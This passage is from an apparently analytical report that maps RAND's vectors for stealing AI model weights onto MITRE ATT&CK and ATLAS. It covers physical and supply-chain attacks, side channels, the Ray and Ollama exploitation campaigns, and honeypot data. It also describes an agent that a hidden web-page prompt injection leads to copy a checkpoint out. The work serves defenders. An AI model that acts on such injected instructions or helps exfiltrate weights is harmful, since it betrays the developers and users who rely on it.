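| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Partial | T1040 Network Sniffing; T1123 Audio Capture | Planted microphones; people listening in person |
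| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | Partial | T1200 Hardware Additions; T1219.003 Remote Access Hardware | Getting into the building; removing a drive |
| | Planted portable devices | Full | T1091; T1200 | – |
| | Access to devices in other places | Partial | T1200 | Stealing a laptop; searching a phone at a border |
| | Evading physical access controls | Partial | T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application; T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services | Copying a key card |
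| | Penetrating hardware protections | None | – | – |
| | Armed break-in | None | – | – |
| | Military takeover | None | – | – |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | Full | T1195.002 Compromise Software Supply Chain; T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | – |
| | Outside code in the codebase | Full | T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools; T1195.002 | – |
| | Vendors with access to information | Full | T1199 Trusted Relationship | Data that a vendor keeps on its own systems |

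Five vectors match fully, four partially and four not at all. All three supply chain vectors have a full match, but only one of the seven physical access vectors does. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*, a guide to linking incident records with ATT&CK, describes physical attacks as "out of scope".

In practice, MITRE ATT&CK covers some attacks that need physical access or proximity. In July 2026, its *Initial Access* tactic had 11 techniques, including Hardware Additions and one for joining a Wi-Fi network, which requires a person or device nearby. None of the 11 covers entering a building. *Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* (McGrath, Scott and Slone, 2023), a study for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also found that physical actions are rare in ATT&CK.

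Whether MITRE ATT&CK covers attacks through vendors is the most debatable question here. Its *Trusted Relationship* technique (2018) mentions contractors for heating, lifts and physical security. That technique covers a thief who uses the security contractor's remote link to the cameras, but no ATT&CK technique covers the contractor's guard holding a door open.

The matching entries also differ in how well they are documented. MITRE lists 28 procedure examples for Replication Through Removable Media and 15 for Trusted Relationship, but only one for Hardware Additions and none for Compromise Hardware Supply Chain. MITRE says public reports of attackers using Hardware Additions are scarce, although many red teams use the technique. Altered hardware is hard to detect, so the low counts are only weak evidence that these attacks are rare.

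### Crossing an air gap

People who use an air-gapped network still have to bring in software and data, often on USB drives. Malware on an ordinary office computer can copy itself to a drive and run when someone plugs that drive into an isolated machine. It then saves what it finds to the drive and passes the data on when the drive returns to a connected computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Communication Through Removable Media* (2017) attributes a tool that does this to APT28. Attackers can also use the drives to send commands to the isolated machine.

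RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 malware frameworks, or sets of malicious tools, that were used over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks through USB devices. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half of the frameworks exploited a software flaw to run as soon as someone inserted the drive, and almost half could receive commands as well as send data out.

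This is good evidence that states put sustained effort into attacking isolated networks. It probably understates how often they do so, because many of the frameworks ran for years before anyone detected them. But it doesn't show how often the attackers got what they wanted. Stolen documents also fit on any drive, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes.

An air gap can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that many secret US networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. An attacker with malware already inside the network could wait for such a connection.

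A developer that filters MITRE ATT&CK by operating system could miss some attacks that use removable media. AI training clusters mostly run Linux, but *Replication Through Removable Media* (2017) lists only Windows. The entry on relaying commands through removable media does include Linux.

The same entry covers planted devices. The criminal group FIN7, for instance, mailed infected USB drives to its targets. Agent.btz, which infected US Defense Department computers in 2008, appears in both lists. MITRE ATT&CK describes how the malware copied itself to drives and created a file to start it automatically, while RAND reports that the infected drive turned up in a car park on a military base in the Middle East. An administrator can block the automatic start, but stopping people from plugging in drives they find takes a clear rule and some training.

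### How equipment leaks secrets

A chip works by switching tiny currents on and off in a pattern that depends on the data. The switching slightly changes how much power the machine draws, and it produces radio waves, heat and sometimes sound. Engineers call these by-products emanations. Reading secrets from them is one kind of side-channel attack; other kinds use clues such as how long a calculation takes.

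The attacker records the signal while the machine uses the secret, for example to decrypt a file, and works out which secret would have produced that recording. A single recording is usually too noisy, so the attacker averages many, which reduces random noise by the square root of the number of recordings. Averaging 10,000 recordings reduces it a hundredfold.

This works well against a decryption key because the key is short and the machine uses it repeatedly. The attacker can also check the result, since only the right key will decrypt the file, so the recordings don't have to reveal every bit. If they reveal all but 40 bits of a 256-bit key, and the attacker knows which positions are missing, 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities remain. A computer that tests a billion a second would get through them in about 18 minutes.

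A model also uses its weights repeatedly, but most side channels are far too slow to recover terabytes. An attacker also has no quick way to check whether one weight among billions is correct. A model can tolerate some wrong bits, unlike a key, which a single wrong bit makes useless, but this advantage is small given how much larger the weights are.

According to RAND, the US government has known about emanations since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on them didn't appear until 1985. The CIA once studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. In 2023, researchers showed that a phone's microphone can, at least in some circumstances, record typing clearly enough to identify passwords. A thief who infected an engineer's phone could try this without going near the data centre.

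The evidence on AI accelerators is thinner. RAND considers them more vulnerable than older kinds of chip because they are relatively new, and cites research in which information leaked between parts of a multi-GPU system. It cites no case of anyone using a side channel to steal a frontier model's weights or the key to them.

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the machines that handle weights in shielded racks. Their draft also calls for radio shielding in the building and power conditioning, which helps stop signals from escaping along the electricity supply. It draws on ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified information. A developer has to plan for much of this before construction.

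ATT&CK has no entry for reading emanations. Its closest technique, Exfiltration Over Other Network Medium, covers an attacker who sends data out by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio channel. Researchers have built malware that makes a computer transmit data through its speakers, its memory or the cable to its hard drive. But someone who listens to emanations from outside may not need any malware on the computer, so the computer's logs would look normal.

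### Getting at the hardware

Physical access can be cheap to exploit. In one of RAND's examples, thieves posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which record typing, in the hope of stealing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2024, RAND put the price of a USB cable with a hidden chip that allows remote control at $180. The SANS Internet Storm Center has since described the NanoKVM, a small device that starts at $30 and lets someone operate a computer's keyboard and screen remotely.

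ATT&CK covers this last kind of device well. ATT&CK's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) explains that such hardware may let an intruder bypass security software, and suggests looking for the names these devices report when plugged in. An intruder can change these names, so blocking unapproved devices is safer.

Most of what ATT&CK leaves out happens before anyone connects a device. McGrath and colleagues therefore called for a physical counterpart for analysts to use alongside it. They classify an attack by its final, harmful step. In their terms, an intruder who breaks in and copies the weights onto a drive commits a cyber attack with a physical step, while one who carries the server away commits a physical attack. The same locks and guards might stop both attacks, so it makes sense to plan for them together.

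*PACT*, the Physical Access & Control Taxonomy, is a community project intended to meet this need. Its matrix uses ATT&CK's layout and includes following someone through a door, cloning a badge, disabling a camera, planting a surveillance device and stealing server hardware. A company that used it with ATT&CK would have entries for the main gaps in all four partial matches, but it would gain nothing for the four vectors with no match, because *PACT* has no technique for side channels, opening protected chips or armed force.

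A machine's chips may protect their contents even from an intruder who reaches it. RAND describes several ways round this protection. Attackers can freeze memory chips so that they keep their data through a restart, disturb a chip's clock or voltage until it skips an instruction, or remove a chip's cover and study the circuits. These attacks take expertise that probably only large organisations develop, though skilled state teams are capable of them.

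These attacks are a problem for confidential computing, which uses hardware features to hide data from other software on a machine, and even from its operator. A developer might use it to run a model in somebody else's data centre, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models for commercial versions exclude physical attacks. In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking also depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protection may weaken the accelerator's too.

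A developer that relies on confidential computing therefore still needs to control physical access to the machines. The draft standard calls for tamper protection around the parts of the accelerator where data is unencrypted, and for accelerators that can isolate their own memory. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them while the next chips are still being designed.

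### Equipment altered before delivery

Many people handle a server and its parts before it reaches a data centre. A chip designer or manufacturer could add a hidden circuit. A supplier could alter the firmware, the software built into a component. A dealer could sell counterfeit parts to a legitimate distributor. Someone could also intercept a delivery, change a part and send the parcel on, which security specialists call interdiction.

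MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) describes counterfeit sales and interdiction, but none of its five procedure examples involves altered hardware. RAND's evidence is also uneven, since it includes both the well-documented rigging of Crypto AG cipher machines and an allegation that China tampered with server hardware.

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, tested how a hidden circuit might leak a model from a wireless device. Every Wi-Fi transmission consists of frames, and each frame starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The circuit reads weights from memory and makes tiny changes to this pattern, enough to encode one byte per frame. The intended receiver still gets its message, while an eavesdropper within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes. The number of frames needed is

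N_f = (N_w × p) / (8 × B)

where *N_w* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bits in each, and *B* the number of bytes hidden in each frame.

The researchers leaked four small models, including two that classify images and one that detects objects. Over a stable, fast connection, leaking even the largest took less than two hours. When noise corrupted some bits, they sent the weights several times and took a majority vote on each bit. The added circuit increased the use of the chip's logic by only about 1%, so an inspector could easily miss it.

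The prototype had no AI accelerator because the test board had no room for one, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the radio channel works, but not that anyone has hidden the complete system in a working AI chip. It also assumes that the attacker already knows the model's architecture and can get the designer or factory to make the change.

The result does not easily apply to a data centre, where accelerators normally communicate by cable. Even with a radio, sending a two-terabyte model at one byte per frame would take two trillion frames, or more than six years at 10,000 frames a second. A 256-bit key would take 32 frames. Earlier researchers mostly used channels like this to leak keys, and key theft is also the more plausible danger for a frontier developer.

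### A tampered network card

Suppose someone intercepts a network card on its way to a training cluster, changes its firmware and reseals the box. The card works normally but also copies some of the data passing through it and sends the copies to the thief.

RAND's list classes tampering with a card in a warehouse as an attack through services and equipment. ATT&CK covers it under Compromise Hardware Supply Chain. ATT&CK probably includes this tampering but excludes bribery and lock-picking because the altered card becomes part of the victim's network. The limits of the victim's sensors alone don't explain the exclusion, since nobody at the developer has ever seen the warehouse either. *Admitting the Elephantine Void Between Kinetic and Cyber Threats*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, similarly argues that ATT&CK treats hardware as a way in because it models what attackers do inside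 networks.

The developer has two chances to notice the card, one of which comes when the server starts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* recommends looking for unexpected firmware versions, failed signature checks and changes in the hardware inventory. These checks work best if the developer has a trustworthy record of how the card should look. If the card was altered before its first use, the developer could mistake the altered version for the normal one unless they compare it with the manufacturer's own record.

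The other chance to detect the tampering comes when the card sends data out. The card handles the server's traffic, so monitoring software on that server may not detect what the card adds. A separate device further along the network could detect a connection to an unfamiliar address. An analyst would probably record this as exfiltration first, and find the tampering only after somebody removed and examined the card.

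ATT&CK covers little of what happens inside the card. MITRE's *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix 3.0* (2025) is a separate framework for attacks on embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment. MITRE created it because ATT&CK lacked a dedicated focus on these systems. A team investigating the card might need both frameworks.

Encryption can make the network card much less useful to the thief. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, so a network card would handle only scrambled data. But the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a hidden circuit there would still be dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection, tests for counterfeit parts and a range of suppliers.

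### Robbers and soldiers

People have used force against data centres. RAND cites the fourth break-in in two years at a Chicago facility, where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers entered data centres and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Neither case shows that anyone would use such force to copy files such as model weights.

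There is a reasonable argument for leaving both vectors off a technical list. No company can defeat an army, and a security engineer can't prevent a military takeover by changing a setting. Staff also don't need guidance to detect one. Defending a country's buildings against foreign troops is the government's job, and entries that nobody in the company can act on draw attention away from those they can.

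But how much such an attack would achieve depends partly on decisions the developer makes beforehand, including where to build and how many sites should hold a copy of the weights. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have used state power to carry out operations on their own soil. A developer who thought only about network intrusions might choose a country for its cheap electricity without considering who could send soldiers into the site.

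The developer also has to decide whether staff should be able to destroy the keys in an emergency. Overwriting a two-terabyte file at two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, and every copy has to be overwritten too. Destroying a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. Walls and guards then only need to delay attackers until someone can destroy the key.

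Destroying the key has drawbacks. Accelerators that are running the model hold unencrypted weights, so staff would have to cut their power too, and even then frozen memory can keep its contents for a while. A false alarm would shut down the service, and a saboteur might trigger one deliberately. The company needs a spare key elsewhere so that it doesn't lose its own model, but nobody on site should be able to retrieve that key, since attackers could force them to.

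The nuclear industry decides how much force to prepare for by setting a "design basis threat", which McGrath and colleagues describe as a written account of the type, make-up and capabilities of the attackers that a site must withstand. An AI developer could use the same method. It could, for example, plan to hold off a small armed gang until the police arrive, and agree with the government in advance who would deal with anything larger. Armed attacks therefore belong on a list of threats used to plan data centre security, though ATT&CK can reasonably leave them out.

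## Training and serving clusters compared with the cloud matrix

Guards and locks keep people away from the machines that hold the weights, but most attackers would try to reach them over a network. AI developers run these machines in clusters, which are groups of servers that work together on one job. One cluster may train a model while another answers customers' requests.

ATT&CK has no matrix for AI clusters. The closest are two subsets of its Enterprise techniques, one for containers and one for infrastructure as a service (IaaS). MITRE defines IaaS as cloud-hosted infrastructure such as virtual machines, storage and databases.

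### Where the weights are unencrypted

Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit, but an accelerator has to decrypt them before computing with them. Tracing a checkpoint through a training job shows where else someone could read the weights.

The checkpoint starts in shared storage. The storage system may encrypt its disks, but it normally decrypts a file for any account with permission to open it. A researcher then submits a job to the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers. The scheduler starts programs that can read the weights, although it doesn't hold the weights itself.

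On each server, the job typically runs in a container, which separates it from other programs. Containers on one server usually share an operating system, so a flaw in the separation can expose data in other containers. The job reads its part of the checkpoint into the server's ordinary memory. The driver, the software that operates the accelerator, then helps copy it into the accelerator's memory. Unless the developer uses confidential computing, the weights are readable in both places.

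During training, the accelerators exchange results over a fast dedicated network called the interconnect. Depending on how engineers have divided the work, this traffic can include pieces of the weights. Each server also has a management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. An attacker who takes over the controller may be able to change what the server runs the next time it starts.

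After training, a program called a serving engine loads the weights and answers requests. Researchers may also load a copy into a notebook, a web page where they write and run code a few lines at a time.

An attacker can get much more of the weights from some parts of a cluster than from others. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and each accelerator has 100 gigabytes of memory. The model has to be split across at least 20 accelerators, so someone who reads the memory of one gets at most 5% of it. A job with permission to read the checkpoint can get all of it. The scheduler, which starts such jobs, may therefore be a better target than any single accelerator, even though it holds no weights.

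### What the two matrices cover

MITRE added its container matrix in 2021. According to Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021), users had often asked for one, and the few references to containers in earlier versions did not give defenders a full picture. One inspiration was Microsoft's matrix for Kubernetes, a program that runs containers across many servers.

LIFARS's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021) quotes a member of the ATT&CK team who described the use of containers to collect and exfiltrate sensitive data as "publicly under reported". This helped persuade the team to cover containers. But in August 2026, MITRE's container matrix had ten tactics, which did not include Collection or Exfiltration. The matrix covers ways to get into a container and break out of it, but has no technique for copying a checkpoint. The Linux techniques fill much of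 this gap, so an analyst needs to consult both.

MITRE's IaaS matrix includes both collection and exfiltration as tactics. A copy from before version 19 lists four collection techniques and two for exfiltration. These techniques fit the theft of a checkpoint from rented cloud storage better than theft from a developer's own data centre.

Other gaps depend on the component. Sometimes ATT&CK describes the act, but its platforms, data sources and detection advice do not mention the component, so defenders have to work out what the act would look like on that component. More rarely, ATT&CK seems to omit the act itself. The table applies this distinction to each layer.

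| Layer | Readable weights? | Closest ATT&CK techniques | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Yes, a share of the model | T1005 Data from Local System | The act of reading data that another program left in the accelerator |
| Drivers and firmware | No, but they control access to the accelerator | T1068 Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; T1542.002 Component Firmware | Examples involving accelerators |
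| Interconnect | Sometimes | T1040 Network Sniffing | Advice specific to links between accelerators |
| Management controller | No | T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services; T1542 Pre-OS Boot | A platform for the controller |
| Job scheduler | No | T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application; T1053.007 Container Orchestration Job | A platform for schedulers |
| Containers | Yes, while the program runs | T1610 Deploy Container; T1611 Escape to Host | Collection and exfiltration in the container matrix |
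| Checkpoint storage | Yes, for accounts with permission | T1530 Data from Cloud Storage; T1005 | Little |
| Serving engine | Yes | T1190 | A platform for serving engines |
| Notebooks | Yes, if a researcher loads them | T1204 User Execution; T1059.006 Python | A platform for notebooks |

The missing platforms are the clearest of these gaps. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists 11 platforms for version 20, and none is specific to accelerators, management controllers or job schedulers. Version 20 added techniques for direct and indirect prompt injection, but these concern a model's input text rather than the machines that run it.

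Detection advice can also overlook the accelerator even when the technique itself covers it. In MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the sub-technique Compute Hijacking covers attackers who use a victim's machines for heavy calculations, such as mining cryptocurrency. It applies to containers and IaaS, and one of its procedure examples involves mining on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI accelerator. But three of its five detection analytics look for high use of the main processor (CPU), the other two look for heavy use in general, and none mentions GPUs. A miner that runs on a GPU may use fairly little of the CPU.

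AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, which adapts the same entry for Amazon's cloud, does advise customers to watch for new containers that request a lot of CPU or GPU capacity, especially in parts of a system that don't normally do heavy computing. This advice would help an ordinary company more than an AI developer, because nearly every job on a training cluster requests GPUs. The developer would need to compare each request with the work it expects from that account.

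Similarly, the procedure examples for altered component firmware in MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) involve hard drives and WatchGuard network security devices, not accelerators. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.002 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) recommends looking for unsigned or unexpected firmware updates. This would make sense for accelerators too, if the developer knows what their firmware should look like.

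A developer can partly make up for these gaps by choosing its own set of ATT&CK techniques. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has done this for Linux machines in IaaS clouds and explains how other organisations can do it. Such a set makes ATT&CK easier to use on a cluster, but the developer would still have to write its own entries for acts that ATT&CK leaves out.

### The attacks on Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that AI developers use to run Python workloads across many machines. By default, users can submit programs to the cluster through its Jobs API without logging in. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the public record of this flaw, the vendor disputes it because Ray's documentation says to use the software only inside a strictly controlled network. From version 2.52.0, customers can require a token, but many operators had already put Ray servers on the open internet.

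Attackers exploited these servers from September 2023 to March 2024 in a campaign called ShadowRay, which has entries in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. MITRE cites researchers who considered it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. In ATT&CK, MITRE classes the break-ins as T1190 and records that the attackers stole computing power and exposed sensitive data.

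The number of victims is uncertain. The OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, refers to thousands of companies. Oligo, the security company that discovered the campaign, later said it had seen only a few thousand exposed servers at the time. Not every exposed server belongs to a different company or is broken into.

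*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported that attackers were using the same flaw again in November 2025 to turn clusters into a botnet that spread by itself. BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits unpatched Ray AI framework flaw* describes one wave that delivered malware through the code-hosting service GitLab until 5 November and a second that started using GitHub on 17 November. The malware mined the cryptocurrency Monero and limited its CPU use to about 60% so that operators wouldn't notice it immediately. A detection rule that looks only for very high CPU use could also miss it.

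By then, far more Ray servers were exposed to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's count of more than 230,000.

None of these accounts shows that anyone copied a model's weights in either campaign. The attackers could probably have read any checkpoint that the cluster's jobs could read, but mining offered quick money and didn't require them to work out what the files were. The lack of a reported theft is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who wanted the weights would have had good reason not to install a miner, which might attract attention.

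ATT&CK has techniques for what the miners did, but its detection advice for T1190, to look for an odd request followed by errors and an unexpected program, fits Ray poorly because Ray normally runs programs that users submit. Defenders would do better to check who submitted each job and whether that person should be using the cluster.

### Leftover memory, a poisoned package and shared notebooks

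In January 2024, researchers disclosed a GPU vulnerability called LeftoverLocals. According to RAND, a malicious program on the same system could use it to extract private GPU memory, which might include weights or a model's responses. RAND cites no theft that used the flaw. An attacker would already need to be able to run code on the machine, and might get only fragments of a model split across many accelerators. The flaw matters most where programs from unrelated users share hardware, so a developer can reduce the risk by keeping unrelated jobs off the machines that hold its weights.

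The malicious torchtriton package took sensitive data from infected systems, but RAND doesn't mention weights in its account of the attack. RAND also describes shared notebooks that contained malicious code on Google Colab, a service for running code online. A researcher who ran one could give the attacker access to their Google Drive, including any checkpoint stored there.

### Decoy model servers

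Serving engines can have the same weakness as Ray. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, has no login by default, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-63389. One of its commands uploads a model's weights to another server, so if a company exposes Ollama to the internet, strangers may be able to copy a model it has privately fine-tuned. A second flaw, CVE-2026-85180, lets an attacker make the server send requests to internal addresses, some of which can return cloud credentials.

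Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, studied what attackers do when they find such a server. They ran four honeypots (fake servers that record everything visitors try) for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. At each location, one honeypot gave fixed replies, while the other remembered its visitors and could answer simple prompts such as sums. None ran a real model, but the researchers added delays to imitate one loading.

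The honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses:

| Type of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Prompts and other uses of a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading models to the server | 3,832 | 1.3% |
| Creating models | 121 | 0.04% |
| Uploading models elsewhere | 24 | 0.01% |
| Deleting models | 6 | 0.002% |

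The total overstates the number of attacks, because one address sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot and some visitors were legitimate services that scan the whole internet. But Elzer and colleagues also recorded attempts to install cryptocurrency miners, find cloud credentials and read private files.

The 24 upload requests, from 12 addresses, are the most relevant to weight theft because the upload command is the one that would send a model's weights elsewhere. But none named a real model. Fourteen gave outside web addresses and the others gave file paths, which suggests that the senders were testing for software flaws. The study therefore contains no clear example of attempted weight theft.

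The honeypots advertised models such as Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so a thief had no reason to take them. The study therefore provides little evidence of how attackers would treat a server with a valuable secret model. It does show that attackers find exposed model servers and try to exploit known flaws in them, which is a good reason to keep any server that holds private weights off the open internet.

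### Whether machine-learning software needs its own entries

Two of RAND's AI-specific vectors cover attacks on this software. By the same rules as before, ATT&CK fully matches both.

| Vector | Match | Closest ATT&CK entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | Full | T1190; T1210; T1068 | Reading leftover accelerator memory |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | Full | T1195 Supply Chain Compromise, with its three sub-techniques; T1204 User Execution | Tampering with training labels or with the model itself |

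Of the 35 vectors compared so far, 18 match fully, 11 match partially and six have no match. The remaining three vectors involve sending questions or instructions to a model.

The omission of model tampering matters little for weight theft. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that attackers can fine-tune a model on poisoned data or change its weights directly during transfer or storage. Such tampering mainly alters how the model behaves, but RAND points out that it could help a thief if the developer relies on that model for security, such as to spot malicious network traffic.

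The two vectors are also easy to confuse. RAND lists the Ray flaws under deliberate supply chain compromise, although nobody seems to have planted them. They fit better under existing vulnerabilities, where a developer would look for missing logins and unsafe settings.

Neither vector arguably needs its own entry, because attackers have used both kinds of weakness against many other programs. Ray and Ollama let people in without a password, and in the torchtriton attack, a malicious package replaced a trusted one. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly separates such problems from attacks that manipulate a model's behaviour.

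RAND says that machine-learning software is less secure than most software, and that attacking it takes less skill with vulnerabilities but more knowledge of machine learning. Developers build it quickly and use unaudited firmware. In 2024, people were still reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate, and no public programmes paid outsiders to find them. RAND concludes that developers can't assume even core tools from trusted organisations are secure.

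The Ray attacks support the first part of this answer. Attackers were still exploiting a publicly known weakness two years after the first campaign began, and the number of exposed servers had grown enormously. Operators who ignored the documentation are partly to blame, but software that runs strangers' programs by default makes that mistake very dangerous.

The evidence that these attacks require different skills is weaker. Someone who submits a job to Ray and installs a miner needs to know almost nothing about machine learning. Some visitors to the honeypots knew Ollama well enough to hide commands in a model's configuration, but that is knowledge of one program. Weight theft might demand more, because the thief has to recognise which files make up a complete checkpoint and know how to reassemble a divided model.

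Existing ATT&CK techniques describe nearly all of these acts, so the sceptic is mostly right about ATT&CK. GPU monitoring and advice on scheduler logs would help defenders more than a new set of techniques. RAND's separate entries are still useful in planning as a reminder to check research software. They could become less useful as that software matures, but defenders would still need to monitor accelerators directly, because a tool that watches only the CPU can miss much of the accelerators' activity.

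## MITRE ATLAS and attacks on the model itself

The attacker sends text to a model in three of RAND's vectors: prompt-triggered code execution, model extraction and distillation. ATT&CK describes attacks on computers and networks, and MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics, the techniques under them, and case studies of the techniques in use. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and MITRE has adapted several of their descriptions to AI. The description of Lateral Movement, for example, mentions attackers moving toward model registries, notebooks and training pipelines.

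ATLAS links each tactic it borrows from ATT&CK to the original, but one link is out of date. ATLAS still pairs Defense Evasion with TA0005, which ATT&CK has used since April 2026 for a narrower tactic, Stealth. A team that matches records from the two catalogues by identifier would miss the attacks on security tools that ATT&CK now puts under Defense Impairment.

The other two tactics are unique to ATLAS. AI Model Access means getting some level of access to a model. This can be as much as complete knowledge of its internals, including the weights, or as limited as sending it questions like any other customer, which MITRE covers under *AI Model Inference API Access*. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on the model, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on or crafting misleading inputs.

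A 2019 attack on ProofPoint's email filter used both tactics. Researchers noticed that the filter left its scores in the headers of emails. They sent many emails through it (AI Model Access), trained their own model on the scores, and used that copy to find words that the filter scored favorably (AI Attack Staging). Malicious emails containing those words then got past the real filter.

### Growth toward agents

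ATLAS has more than tripled in size since MITRE (2021) launched its website.

| Release | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | 57 |

The May figures come from a copy of the data file published by MITRE (2026) and from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. By July, ATLAS had 68 case studies.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents, models that can act for a user by running commands, opening files or sending email. In September 2025, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, taking credentials from that configuration, and making the agent send data out with its own tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies has contributed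 more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. ATLAS's case studies show why OpenClaw was worth investigating. One researcher found hundreds of its control panels on the open internet, some of which exposed keys to other services. The researcher also published a poisoned add-on for the assistant, which 16 people ran within eight hours.

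These additions matter for weight theft if an AI developer gives agents access to its research systems. Suppose an agent can read checkpoint storage and upload files, and it opens a web page containing hidden instructions to copy a checkpoint to an outside address. An analyst using the older ATT&CK techniques would record the use of a valid account and an upload. With ATLAS's technique for exfiltration through an agent's tools, the analyst would also have reason to check what the agent had been reading.

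### Weight theft in the case studies

ATLAS covers far more than theft. Its cases include users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, and a man who wore wigs to fool an automated identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. Neither kind of attack would help anyone copy a model's weights, so neither belongs on RAND's list. RAND's list covers bribery, break-ins and military force more fully than ATLAS does.

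RAND treats model theft as the attacker's goal, whereas in ATLAS it is often preparation for something else. According to the Full AI Model Access entry on PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, attackers may exfiltrate a model to craft and test misleading inputs offline, where defenders will struggle to notice.

Microsoft's red team did this in 2020 in an exercise against an internal Azure service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the team logged in with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and exfiltrated both. It then used them to work out inputs that would disrupt the service. CyberDefenders describes what appears to be the same exercise, but says the team rebuilt the model by querying it, which is a different attack and would need different defences.

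To see how much evidence ATLAS offers on weight theft, I counted the case studies in which someone gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems and copied a model's weights from them. I used MITRE's summaries of all 68 cases, plus the individual steps of the Azure case because its summary mentions only exfiltrated data.

Only the Azure exercise qualifies. A looser rule would add three more cases, all of them also the work of researchers:

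- Trend Micro found over 1,000 models in private storage that its owners had left open to the internet.
- A researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, and employees of the real companies joined them, which gave the researcher access to any models they uploaded.
- The security company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app, including some that were encrypted on the phone, by capturing them after the app had decrypted them.

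The Google Photos models are real weights, but Google had put them on its customers' phones. Frontier developers normally keep their best models on their own or rented servers, where the same method wouldn't work, although those models are also unencrypted while in use.

The count includes no real-world theft of weights by intrusion. MITRE labels 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises and 18 as incidents, although CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. A case summary can also leave out a theft that was incidental to the attack, and victims may not disclose thefts. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often weights are stolen, but it does show that a developer can't learn much about weight theft from ATLAS's cases.

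ATLAS also adds little about how a thief would move the file. Its technique for ordinary theft of AI files is Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and PromptRiskDB's entry of the same name refers readers to ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic.

### The last three vectors

The table compares the remaining vectors with both catalogues, under the same rules as before.

| RAND vector | ATT&CK version 20 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
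| Prompt-triggered code execution | Full: direct and indirect prompt injection; T1059 Command and Scripting Interpreter | Full: LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Model extraction | None | Partial: Extract AI Model |
| Model distillation | None | Full: Extract AI Model |

This completes the comparison with ATT&CK. Of RAND's 38 vectors, 19 match fully, 11 match partially and eight have no match.

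The verdict on distillation is the least certain. A large campaign needs many accounts, and ATT&CK has a technique for setting up accounts, which could count as a partial match. But attackers open accounts for many other reasons, and a customer can distill a model on a small scale with just one.

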